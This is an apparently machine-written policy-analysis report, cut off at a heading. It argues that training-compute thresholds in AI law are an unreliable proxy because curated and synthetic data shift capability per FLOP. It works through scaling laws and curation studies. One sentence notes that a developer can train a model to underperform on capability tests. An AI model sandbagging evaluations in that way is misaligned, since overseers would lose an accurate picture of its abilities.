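# Why training compute is an unreliable regulatory proxy when data quality varies

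## Training compute and why regulators measure it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have used it to identify which general-purpose models (models that handle many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT) should get extra oversight. They set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law presumes something about a model or imposes a requirement. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and usually 10^26 in the United States.

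Regulators count training operations because they can measure them, and they use the count as a proxy for how capable a model is and how much damage it could do. A known weakness is that the count doesn't reflect data quality. Two developers can use the same number of operations, one training on unsorted web pages and the other on text that it has filtered, balanced and partly rewritten, and end up with models of different ability. How much this matters depends on how operations translate into ability and on what regulators want the threshold to do.

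### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s would be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP in twelve weeks would take about 4,400 of these chips, and more in practice because real training runs fall short of top speed.

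Nobody has to watch the chips to get a usable figure. For most language models a simple estimate will do:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and using the error to work out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training on another 2 trillion tokens would put the model above the threshold.

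D only counts tokens. A token from a chemistry textbook and a token of spam each take 6N operations to process, and a second pass over the same page takes as many operations as the first. A developer could replace its entire dataset with a better one of the same length without changing C.

People disagree about which operations belong in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In 2024, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow, known as post-training, usually took about 1 per cent as much compute, and developers repeat that work so often that recounting each time would be a burden. The EU chose a wider count, which includes fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that leaving out post-training has a drawback, because by the estimates they cite,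 that small amount of compute can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

### From compute to capability to risk

The reason to expect C to carry any information about ability is an empirical regularity. In pretraining a model learns to predict text, and its loss is a measure of how wrong its predictions are, usually on text held back from training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses the information in text. When researchers train a family of models at increasing scale, the loss falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law. A common form is

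L(C) = E + k · C^(−α)

where E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11 per cent. That is a modest return, but a dependable one, and it lets developers forecast the result of a very expensive run from a set of cheap ones. There is a condition attached. The curve holds for models that share an architecture, a training method and a dataset, and a new dataset can mean new constants.

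Loss is also only indirectly linked to risk. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but because none of these correlations is perfect, compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". To illustrate how the imperfections compound, if each correlation were 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

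Capability improves unevenly as loss falls. On a few tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until they grew larger still. On others, ability seemed to appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, scored close to zero at arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* responds that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, because what matters about a sum is whether the answer is right.

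Newer figures cast further doubt on this link. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed loss as a basis for shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimated the trend for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws attention to the slower period, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with nearly the same loss. On this reading, OpenAI's progress between the two models came almost entirely from post-training and from the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. The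 sample of code is small, and a change in how the models split text into tokens may distort the comparison. Still, Heim and Koessler's 2024 expectation that post-training would not let a model skip several generations of scaling now looks doubtful if only pretraining compute is counted. A count that included post-training compute might be a better proxy.

A model's risk depends on more than its capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Both depend on conditions outside the model, such as whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to misuse it, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. A model of fixed ability can therefore become more or less dangerous over the years without being retrained.

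### Missed and over-included models

Because training compute is a crude proxy for capability, a threshold based on it can miss models whose capability warrants oversight and include others whose capability does not. MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules, illustrates the first error. It normally steers away from toxicity, but when researchers reversed that goal, it produced tens of thousands of candidate poisons in less than six hours, including some known biochemical agents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites it as evidence that small, specialised models can be hazardous too. The second error can occur when a developer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP on poor data or a failed experiment and ends up with a mediocre model that is still subject to the full set of duties.

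Moving a compute threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Heim and Koessler describe this trade-off as it stood in 2024, when the most advanced models had used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold above that range would focus on the few future models most likely to be dangerous, but might miss a risky one. A threshold below it would leave a wide margin of safety but burden many harmless models. To reduce both errors, a regulator needs a proxy that tracks capability more closely, or a second test applied after the first.

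### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede that training compute is only loosely linked to risk, but they still regard it as the best available starting point because regulators can find out early how much compute a training run uses.

A developer can easily calculate training compute as a single number from the model's specifications or records of hardware use, whereas data quality has many dimensions and no standard measure. There is no standard method for counting operations either, but Heim and Koessler think the details matter little when the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20 per cent accounting error equals less than two months of growth.

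Training compute can also be estimated before training ends, and usually before it begins, because developers plan large training runs in advance. A law can therefore require precautions during training, such as security against theft of the model. Capability tests can't be run until a model exists. Even then they are hard to do well, because small changes in a question's wording can shift the results, failing a test does not prove that a model lacks the ability, and a developer can train a model to underperform.

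Outsiders can, in principle, check the training compute that a developer reports. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and a regulator could compare their records with the developer's declaration without learning anything about the model's design or training data. Heim and Koessler list this confidentiality as an advantage, and it does help enforcement, but it also means that even a perfect audit of compute would reveal nothing about data quality. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds, however, that no existing regime has an independent technical means of verifying the compute that developers report, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not always track the exact amount themselves.

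Training compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares start-ups and university groups without a separate exemption. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, using optimistic assumptions about chip rental and excluding staff and experiments. This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost of the $70 million run to $7 million in about seven years.

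Heim and Koessler's remaining argument, about evasion, bears most directly on data. They write that a developer cannot use less compute and keep the same capability, because the two are directly related for a given architecture and training algorithm. That condition leaves out data. If better data lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, the developer can stay below the threshold without giving up capability. Heim and Koessler treat gains in algorithmic efficiency as natural progress, not evasion, and would presumably say the same of better data. The motive makes little difference to the regulator, since the model below the threshold is just as capable either way. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four other routes to frontier capability below a threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos had identified: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing components of existing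 models, enlarging an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs. Choosing, filtering and weighting training data, known as curation, appears to be a fifth route.

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should prompt scrutiny but not settle what is safe. A model that crosses the threshold should undergo notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results should decide which safeguards it needs. The developer should be free to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. Koessler and colleagues likewise recommend compute as the initial filter and capability as the main trigger for further safeguards. They consider risk estimates the ideal basis for such decisions, but still too unreliable to decide anything alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a similar screen, checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before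 it begins a full ecological assessment.

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler's main reply is that this criticism neglects the modest job of thresholds, which is to act as a filter. The reply works well for models that are included unnecessarily, because further testing can release them at moderate cost. It works less well for models the threshold misses, because they aren't examined further unless the law provides another way to include them.

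### The argument in four premises

The objection from data quality is more specific than a general complaint about proxies. It has four premises:

1. A threshold works only if equal compute means roughly equal capability.
2. Data changes capability at equal compute.
3. The change is large enough to move models across the line.
4. The regulator cannot see the change in the FLOP count.

Each gets its own test in what follows, since the argument needs all four.

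A defender of thresholds could dispute the first premise. A filter needs nearly all the models of concern to lie above the line, but it doesn't need equal compute to mean equal capability everywhere on the scale. How much capability can acceptably vary among models trained with similar compute depends on how that variation is distributed. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto built a scaling law from about 100 publicly available models and found that model families differ widely in how efficiently they turn training compute into capability, although a simple general law could account for the differences.

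Few people dispute that high-quality data can make up for a smaller quantity, and Heim and Koessler themselves accept it. It remains unclear which abilities change. A dataset that improves a model's programming may do nothing for its chemistry, and regulators worry about some abilities far more than others.

The third premise concerns the size of the gain from curation, which is the subject of most of the dispute. If good curation made each operation worth three ordinary ones, a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would yield a model comparable to an ordinary one trained with 1.2 × 10^25, and the EU threshold would fall between two models of equal ability. If curation made each operation worth only a tenth more, this could happen only to models within about 10 per cent of the threshold. The practical effect therefore depends on the size of the gain and on how many models are close enough to the threshold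 for the gain to matter.

The fourth premise follows from the formula, in which data appears only as a number of tokens. Heim and Koessler write that compute can stand in for the amount of training data, "but not for the quality". But a regulator may have other sources of information. It can ask what a model was trained on, if the law allows, and the EU's text already lists the quality of training data among the criteria for designating a model that falls below the compute threshold.

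## Data quality and how much compute it saves

To judge whether curation can keep a capable model under a compute threshold, researchers have to convert gains in data quality into a number of training operations. They can define data quality as how much a training token improves a model on a stated target, relative to a token from a stated reference dataset. The target could be low loss on held-out web text or a high score on a school science exam. The reference could be a random sample of web pages or an already cleaned dataset. Once both are stated, researchers can say that a token from one dataset improves the model as much as 1.5 tokens from another, and under some assumptions that ratio converts directly into compute.

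### Why no single ranking of data exists

Data that helps with one target can be useless for another. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which models were trained on text with the tokens about a chosen subject removed. On that subject, their loss fell more slowly with added compute than the loss of models trained on the full text. The filtered dataset was therefore worse for that subject, and increasingly so at larger scale, even though it may have been good for everything else.

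Even for a dataset meant to be good in general, the compute saved depends on the test and on the data it is compared with. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports how much compute one method of choosing pages saved on six benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers. On average, competing methods needed between 1.27 and 2.42 times the compute to match it, depending on the competitor. On XStoryCloze, a test of picking the right ending for a short story, random selection needed up to 3.7 times as much.

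The benefit of better data also depends on the language. In *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset*, DatologyAI (2026) trained bilingual models on half English and half another language, then replaced the English half with its own curated English text. Scores in the other language rose by 8.6 per cent for languages close to English, such as Spanish and German, and by 3.9 per cent for more distant ones, such as Hindi and Arabic. Scores in Bengali did not rise.

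The choice of reference dataset matters just as much. DatologyAI's "uncurated" baseline is a random sample from DCLM and FineWeb2, two public datasets that their makers had already filtered heavily. The same curation would probably show a larger compute saving if it were compared with raw web pages. For a legal threshold, the natural reference would be the data used to train the models lawmakers had in mind when they set it, but nobody has published a multiplier measured against that data.

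Datasets can't be ranked by training loss either, because easy text produces a low loss whether or not the model learns much from it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025) therefore compares datasets by predicted benchmark scores. The benchmarks in all these studies cover areas such as general knowledge, reading and everyday reasoning, so even a well-measured gain on them may reveal little about the abilities that worry regulators most.

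### A loss law with a term for quality

The scaling law in the previous section had compute as its only input. A more detailed version separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N, D and E are defined as before. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this law in 2022 from more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. One set of their constants is A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34, b = 0.28 and E = 1.69. For the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, these constants give a model term of about 0.07 and a data term of about 0.08. Tripling the number of tokens would cut the data term to about 0.06.

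To account for what the tokens contain, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality score Q, which runs from just above 0 up to 1 for clean data:

L(N, D, Q) = E + A/N^a + B/(D^b · Q^γ)

A lower Q increases the data term, as a smaller dataset would, and γ sets the strength of this effect. The paper gives two ways to estimate Q. The simpler one is the share of the data that is uncorrupted, so a dataset with 10 per cent corrupted tokens has Q = 0.9. The other is Q = e^(−Δ), where Δ is a deficiency score that can combine noise, narrow coverage, repetition and the loss of quality from model-written text.

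To test the law, Subramanyam and colleagues damaged clean data. They trained one small model to translate English into German, on 500,000 to 2 million sentence pairs, and another to predict English web text, on 100 million to 10 billion tokens. For each task they used three dataset sizes and seven levels of damage, from 0 to 50 per cent of the samples, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 63 runs per task. They replaced half the tokens in each damaged web sample with random ones, and blanked out half the tokens in each damaged translation sample.

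Loss rose smoothly as Q fell, and the law fitted well. For web text the fitted exponents were b ≈ 0.40 and γ ≈ 0.40. For translation they were b ≈ 0.25 and γ ≈ 0.17. To see what these numbers mean in tokens, it helps to rewrite the denominator:

D^b · Q^γ = (D · Q^(γ/b))^b

The dataset therefore behaves like a clean one with D · Q^(γ/b) tokens. For web text, γ/b is almost exactly 1, so a dataset with half its samples damaged is equivalent to a clean one half its size. The damaged samples contributed next to nothing, even though half the words in them were intact. For translation, γ/b is about 0.7, so the half-damaged dataset is equivalent to a clean one about 62 per cent of its size.

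Subramanyam and colleagues interpret the results more optimistically. Because γ is well below 1 in both tasks, they conclude that effective data shrinks more slowly than quality. But the exponent on effective tokens in their equation is γ/b, not γ, so the conclusion holds for translation but not for web text.

The experiments confirm that a quality term can enter the scaling law as a multiplier on tokens, which the rest of the argument depends on. They don't show how large the multiplier is for real datasets. Each task used a single model size, so the experiments didn't test how data quality interacts with model size. Random word swaps also imitate low-quality web data poorly, since a bad page is more likely to be an advertisement or a list of links than scrambled text. A developer who downloads a trillion tokens also doesn't know their quality value, Q, in advance.

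### From better tokens to a compute multiplier

Suppose that each curated token is worth q reference tokens. Training on D curated tokens then gives the same loss as training on D' = qD reference tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D')^b

The developer's compute budget is C = 6ND. Multiplying both sides by q turns it into a budget for reference tokens:

6ND' = qC

Choosing N and D to minimize loss is now the same problem that a developer with reference data and qC operations would face, so it has the same solution and the same lowest achievable loss. The compute multiplier is how many times as much compute a reference method would need to match a result, and here it equals q.

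In the previous section's example, a curated run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP matches a reference run of 1.2 × 10^25, so q = 3. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for dividing compute between model size and data, the reference run would train a model of about 316 billion parameters on 6.3 trillion tokens. The curated run trains a model of the same size on 2.1 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × 3.16 × 10^11 × 2.1 × 10^12, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold.

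The full factor of three depends on the developer choosing a new model size to suit the better data. With 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the reference data, the best size is about 183 billion parameters. A developer who kept that size and switched to better data would still gain, but possibly by less than a factor of three, because the best model size increases with the effective size of the dataset.

It also requires 2.1 trillion distinct good tokens, and q has to be the same at every scale, so that better data increases the value of each token without changing the exponents. But in the token-filtering experiment above, the exponent changed on the removed subject, so a multiplier measured on a small model would have been wrong for a large one.

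The derivation also leaves out the compute used to curate the data. This hardly matters for simple filters, since one recent pipeline processed about a terabyte of web data in 48.5 processor-hours. Having a large model read or rewrite every page takes far more compute.

Multipliers are easy to misread because loss falls so slowly with compute that a small improvement in loss corresponds to a large amount of compute. With the previous section's illustrative exponent of 0.05, a dataset that cuts the removable loss by 5 per cent has a multiplier of (1/0.95)^20, or about 2.8. If the reference curve is nearly flat, a slight gain in score can look like a tenfold saving in compute.

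### What matched experiments have found

The cleanest evidence comes from matched experiments, in which researchers train the same model twice with the same method and compute and change only the data. The usual point of comparison is DataComp-LM (DCLM), a 2024 project. Its pipeline extracts text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, drops pages that fail simple rules, removes duplicates and then keeps the pages that a small classifier rates highly. The classifier's examples of good text came from a collection of instructions with answers and a collection of questions answered in plain language. DCLM kept 3.8 trillion tokens from 89 snapshots of the web.

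*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline of the same name meant to beat DCLM. It differs from DCLM mainly in how it discards text. FLUX cuts the bad lines from a page and keeps the rest, whereas DCLM usually rejects the whole page. FLUX also uses two classifiers and accepts a page that passes either one. From a single snapshot, it kept 50 billion tokens, compared with DCLM's 40 billion.

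They then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens from each pipeline. The FLUX model averaged 51.9 per cent over nine benchmarks, the DCLM model 50.5, and a model trained on FineWeb, another public dataset, 48.8. The FLUX model reached the DCLM model's final score after 39 billion tokens, using 8.0 × 10^20 FLOP instead of 1.23 × 10^21, a saving of 34.4 per cent, or a multiplier of about 1.5. Because the two models had the same number of parameters, the ratio of 60 to 39 billion tokens is also a direct estimate of q.

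In a German project, making data selection stricter eventually stopped improving the models. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (*From Data to Device*, 2026) had a language model grade 1.4 million web documents for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, then trained a lighter model to imitate the grades across the whole corpus. To test the grades, they trained several 2.7-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. Keeping only pages that scored at least 1 made no difference compared with keeping everything that had passed the basic filters. A minimum score of 2 helped measurably, but raising it to 3 brought no further improvement. A model trained only on pages that the basic filters had rejected did worst, although it too kept improving as training went on.

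For a multilingual study, DatologyAI trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. Curating the English half raised scores in the other language by 3.9 per cent on average, relative to the baseline. Curating both halves with a pipeline built for each language raised them by 16.9 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from work specific to the language. DatologyAI doesn't convert these gains in score into a compute multiplier.

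### The larger figures compare whole models

The same study reports that DatologyAI's models need 4 to 10 times less training compute than strong public ones. This figure comes from a different kind of comparison, in which DatologyAI trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each and compared them with models other companies had released. The models compared differ in size, architecture and training method as well as in data.

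The tenfold case shows how much the other differences can matter. DatologyAI's smaller model used 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP and beat Liquid AI's LFM-2.5-1.2B, which used 1.9 × 10^23. LFM-2.5-1.2B has only 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 28 trillion tokens, or about 24,000 tokens per parameter. A developer might choose this because a small model is cheap to run, but it takes far more training compute to reach a given loss than a larger model trained on fewer tokens.

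If both models had used identical data, the Hoffmann constants would predict losses of 2.11 for DatologyAI's model and 2.10 for Liquid AI's, so nearly all of the tenfold saving would appear without any difference in data. For the losses to be equal, each DatologyAI token would have to be worth about 1.4 Liquid AI tokens. The same calculation for DatologyAI's larger model and SmolLM3-3B, which used about four times as much compute, gives about 1.5. These estimates are rough because 28 trillion tokens is far outside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues studied, and because loss is not a multilingual test score. Still, they are close to the multiplier that Gowtham and colleagues measured directly.

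DatologyAI writes that its gains "persist at frontier scale", and cites Trinity Large as evidence. This model has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active per token, and its developers pretrained it on 17 trillion tokens from DatologyAI's corpus. Its training compute was about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the EU threshold. On a Spanish version of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it scores 77 per cent, against 71 for Qwen3-8B, which used slightly more compute. But Qwen3-8B is a far smaller model with a different design, and DatologyAI reports no second Trinity Large trained on reference data, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the curation. The run shows that a developer can use a curated corpus at that scale, but not that the multiplier persists there.

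*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), a second DatologyAI paper, claims near-frontier accuracy with up to about 150 times less training compute for models that take both images and text as input. This figure compares DatologyAI's largest model trained on curated data, which used 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, with Qwen3.5-4B, which used 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The factor of 150 shouldn't be treated as a data multiplier. DatologyAI's model scores lower, averaging 68.7 per cent on 20 benchmarks against 70.8 for Qwen3.5-4B. The two recipes also differ in much more than data, because Qwen3.5-4B has gone through extensive post-training, which DatologyAI deliberately left out.

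The count covers only the stage in which a model learns from images and text together. It leaves out what matters most for a threshold, the compute used to train the language model that each model started from. The paper lists the same one, Qwen3-4B, for both. DatologyAI's multilingual study puts Qwen3-4B's pretraining compute at 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,300 times what DatologyAI used on top. With that included, the totals are roughly 8.6 × 10^23 and 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the ratio falls from about 150 to 1.1. The narrow count is reasonable for measuring the compute needed to add vision to an existing language model, but a regulator interested in total training compute would see almost no difference between the two models.

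The paper's matched runs, which used the same architecture, method and 25 billion tokens, are more informative. Curation raised the average score by 13.0 points for the smallest model, 11.7 for the middle one and 14.0 for the largest. The smallest curated model, with about a billion parameters, outscored the largest uncurated one, which used 4.4 times as much compute in this stage. This suggests a compute multiplier of at least 4.4, but the uncurated models barely improved with size, going from 53.8 to 54.7 per cent when the parameters doubled, so almost any improvement would translate into a large multiple of compute.

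### How far to trust the measurements

DatologyAI sells data curation and tested its own product in both papers. Gowtham and colleagues also tested a pipeline they had built themselves. Gold and colleagues work at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and had public funding from Bavaria. They had a model to promote but no curation service, and they reported more plainly than the others where filtering stopped helping.

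A filter can also be tuned to the benchmarks used to evaluate it. One of the two FLUX classifiers was trained to recognise pages that resemble practice questions from the nine benchmarks on which Gowtham and colleagues then scored their models. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from a closer match to those benchmarks rather than from better data in general. In a partial check by Gowtham and colleagues, a smaller FLUX model made without the classifiers beat a FineWeb model by only 0.4 percentage points (48.5 to 48.1 per cent) and led on just five of the nine benchmarks.

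*20/20 Vision Language Models* addresses the problem more directly by separating the 11 benchmarks that shaped its curation from nine that did not. Scores rose by 15.4 points on the first group and 7.2 on the second. The difference comes from four benchmarks in the first group that require the model to locate things in an image, where the uncurated model was very weak. Without those four, the first group's gain is 4.8 points, less than the second's. So the average depends heavily on one skill, but the improvement carries over to tests that DatologyAI had not aimed at.

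Contamination is a related worry, because a model can score well from memory if the test questions are in its training data. Gowtham and colleagues searched about 62 million documents for text that overlapped with their benchmarks and removed 243. DatologyAI removed 0.19 per cent of its image-and-text data for the same reason. Searches like these find copied text more reliably than paraphrases. DatologyAI also says it can't remove anything the underlying language model memorised before the experiment began, although that would affect both the curated and uncurated models.

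Scale is the most serious limitation for anyone interested in thresholds. Even the largest matched runs used a tiny fraction of 10^25 FLOP.

| Study | Largest matched run | Compute (FLOP) | Factor below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizrahi and colleagues | A range of model sizes | 6 × 10^21 | 1,700 |
| Gowtham and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^21 | 8,000 |
| DatologyAI's multilingual study | 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens | 1.1 × 10^21 | 9,000 |
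| *20/20 Vision Language Models* | 4 billion parameters, 25 billion tokens (image and text stage only) | 6.6 × 10^20 | 15,000 |
| Gold and colleagues | 2.7 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 3.2 × 10^20 | 31,000 |

Models this small can't do much that would interest a regulator. The FLUX model scored clearly higher than the DCLM model on average across nine benchmarks. But on MMLU, the hardest test of knowledge, FLUX scored 32.1 per cent and DCLM 32.0, where guessing scores 25, so there is hardly any difference to extrapolate from.

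Mizrahi and colleagues come closest to showing whether a dataset's advantage would hold at the EU threshold. They trained 53 models on each dataset, more than 500 in all, using 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP per model, and fitted a curve for each dataset. The curves show whether an advantage grows, shrinks or reverses across a thousandfold range of compute, which a single pair of runs can't show. Reaching the EU threshold still requires extrapolating from their largest run by another factor of 1,700.

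### Why the multiplier changes with compute

A multiplier is likely to shrink as runs get larger, because good text runs out. A developer who has used all of it must either repeat it or accept worse text. According to *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues found that, at a fixed compute budget, a model can train on the same data about four times before the returns fall off markedly. Better text seems to suffer from repetition too, since heavy repetition worsened the loss to a similar degree for every dataset tested in the 2025 paper's own experiments.

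*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also reports that "derived" tokens, which a developer gets by reusing existing data, became less effective as scale increased. Its experiments combined derived and fresh tokens in models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. These models are very small, so the exact rate of decline may not hold for large ones.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that q = 3 holds only for the best tenth of DCLM, about 380 billion tokens. The run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP needs 2.1 trillion tokens, so it would go through that text between five and six times, which would lower the multiplier somewhat. A run of 10^26 FLOP with the same q would need 10.5 trillion tokens, or about 28 passes. Long before the 28th pass, most of the repeated tokens would be worth much less than three reference tokens, so the developer would do better to loosen the filter and accept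 a lower q on more text.

Goyal and colleagues concluded in 2024 that, for models that match images with captions, nobody can choose the best data filter without knowing the compute budget, because a small clean dataset becomes less useful as it is reused. Mizrahi and colleagues report the same pattern for language models, where the best filter becomes less strict as the compute budget grows, though their conclusion relies on extrapolation.

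*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) goes further, showing that a language model can do best with no data filtering at all. Its experiments increased the compute used to train on a limited pool of text, then enlarged the pool. If the result holds at the scale of commercial models, a developer with enough compute and a fixed supply of text gains nothing from filtering it, and the part of the multiplier that comes from filtering falls to 1.

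*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), however, tested how much of a ranked dataset to keep across several model sizes and training lengths. After allowing for random variation between runs, it found no clear relationship between the best share to keep and the compute budget. It attributes its disagreement with Mizrahi and colleagues to their extrapolation. The two studies also ranked documents differently. Mizrahi and colleagues scored them by their similarity to benchmark questions, while *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* used classifiers trained on general collections of good text. The case for looser filters at larger budgets is therefore strongest where a strict filter would force a developer to repeat data many times, and it remains an open question where good text is still plentiful.

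With a multiplier of 1.5, curated runs between about 6.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP would fall below the EU threshold but match reference runs above it. A run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would need a multiplier of at least 2.5. Mizrahi and colleagues report an overall multiplier of 4.7 against unfiltered data but only 2.1 against DCLM's filtered dataset, so such a run would match a 10^25 FLOP run on unfiltered data but not one on DCLM's. Whether these multipliers hold at 10^25 FLOP depends largely on how much good text a developer can find. Adding computer code stretches the supply, as Muennighoff and colleagues found, and so does using looser filters. A developer can also have a model write new text. More than 8 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens in DatologyAI's corpus are synthetic.

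## Synthetic data and distillation: whose compute counts

Language models generated the synthetic part of DatologyAI's corpus. The formula C = 6ND counts only the operations used to train the model that learns from this data, called the student. It leaves out the operations used to generate the data and to train the model that generated it, called the teacher. A developer can therefore lower its own compute count by having a teacher do part of the work. How far this undermines a threshold depends on how the teacher's output becomes training data and how much of the teacher's ability the student acquires.

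### Rewriting web text

The method that uses the least compute is rewriting existing web pages. A developer gives each document from a web archive to a language model with an instruction such as "rewrite this as a tutorial", throws away broken output and mixes the rest with ordinary web text. *BeyondWeb* (2025), another DatologyAI paper, contrasts this with having a large model write textbooks and stories from memory. The facts in a rewritten page come mostly from the original, so a small model can do the rewriting.

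Rewriting a page changes its form and the density of its information. DatologyAI trained models with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. A model trained on two passes of the same good web text averaged 45.5 per cent on 14 benchmarks. Replacing the second pass with plain summaries of that text raised the average to about 47 per cent, roughly the same as using Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks and stories written by a much larger generator. Form matters too, because people mostly use these models for conversation, which makes up less than 2.7 per cent of web text.

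Using a stronger model to generate synthetic data seems to add little. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used models of five sizes to turn the same web pages into worked maths problems. Student models with 1.2 billion parameters averaged 15.3 points on 12 benchmarks when the generator had 1 billion parameters and 14.8 when it had 27 billion. Only the smallest generator, with 270 million parameters, was clearly too weak. The generator also doesn't need to be stronger than the student. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), models with 3 and 8 billion parameters got better at answering questions about a small set of documents by training on rewrites from generators of their own size.

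The compute for synthetic data goes into running the writer, the model that generates the text. Because the writer isn't being trained, each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter instead of 6. A writer with 1.7 billion parameters can produce a trillion tokens with 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about 0.03 per cent of the EU threshold. Processing the source pages takes a similar amount. Niklaus and colleagues used a model of that size to make 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours. REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, used a writer with 70 billion parameters and took about 352,000 GPU-hours.

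### New problems with checked answers

For mathematics and programming, a developer can create problems that nobody has posted online and keep only the answers that pass a check. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs, starts from about 3,000 maths problem templates. A program changes the numbers in a template and recomputes the solution, so each template produces many problems with known answers.

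The programming version takes more steps. *SERA* (2026) describes a method called SWE-smith, which starts with a software project whose automated tests all pass. A program inserts a bug that makes some tests fail, and a model writes a bug report like a user's. The teacher then tries to fix the bug. If the tests pass again, the record of its steps becomes training data for the student.

Unlike rewriting, the check provides evidence that the answer is right. A teacher that solves a problem once in four tries can still supply a dataset of only working solutions. The three failed tries also take compute, so the teacher may generate four tokens for each one in the final dataset. One SWE-smith record cost about 52 cents with Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, as the teacher. A developer who buys access to such a model sees the price but not how many operations the model performed.

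### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

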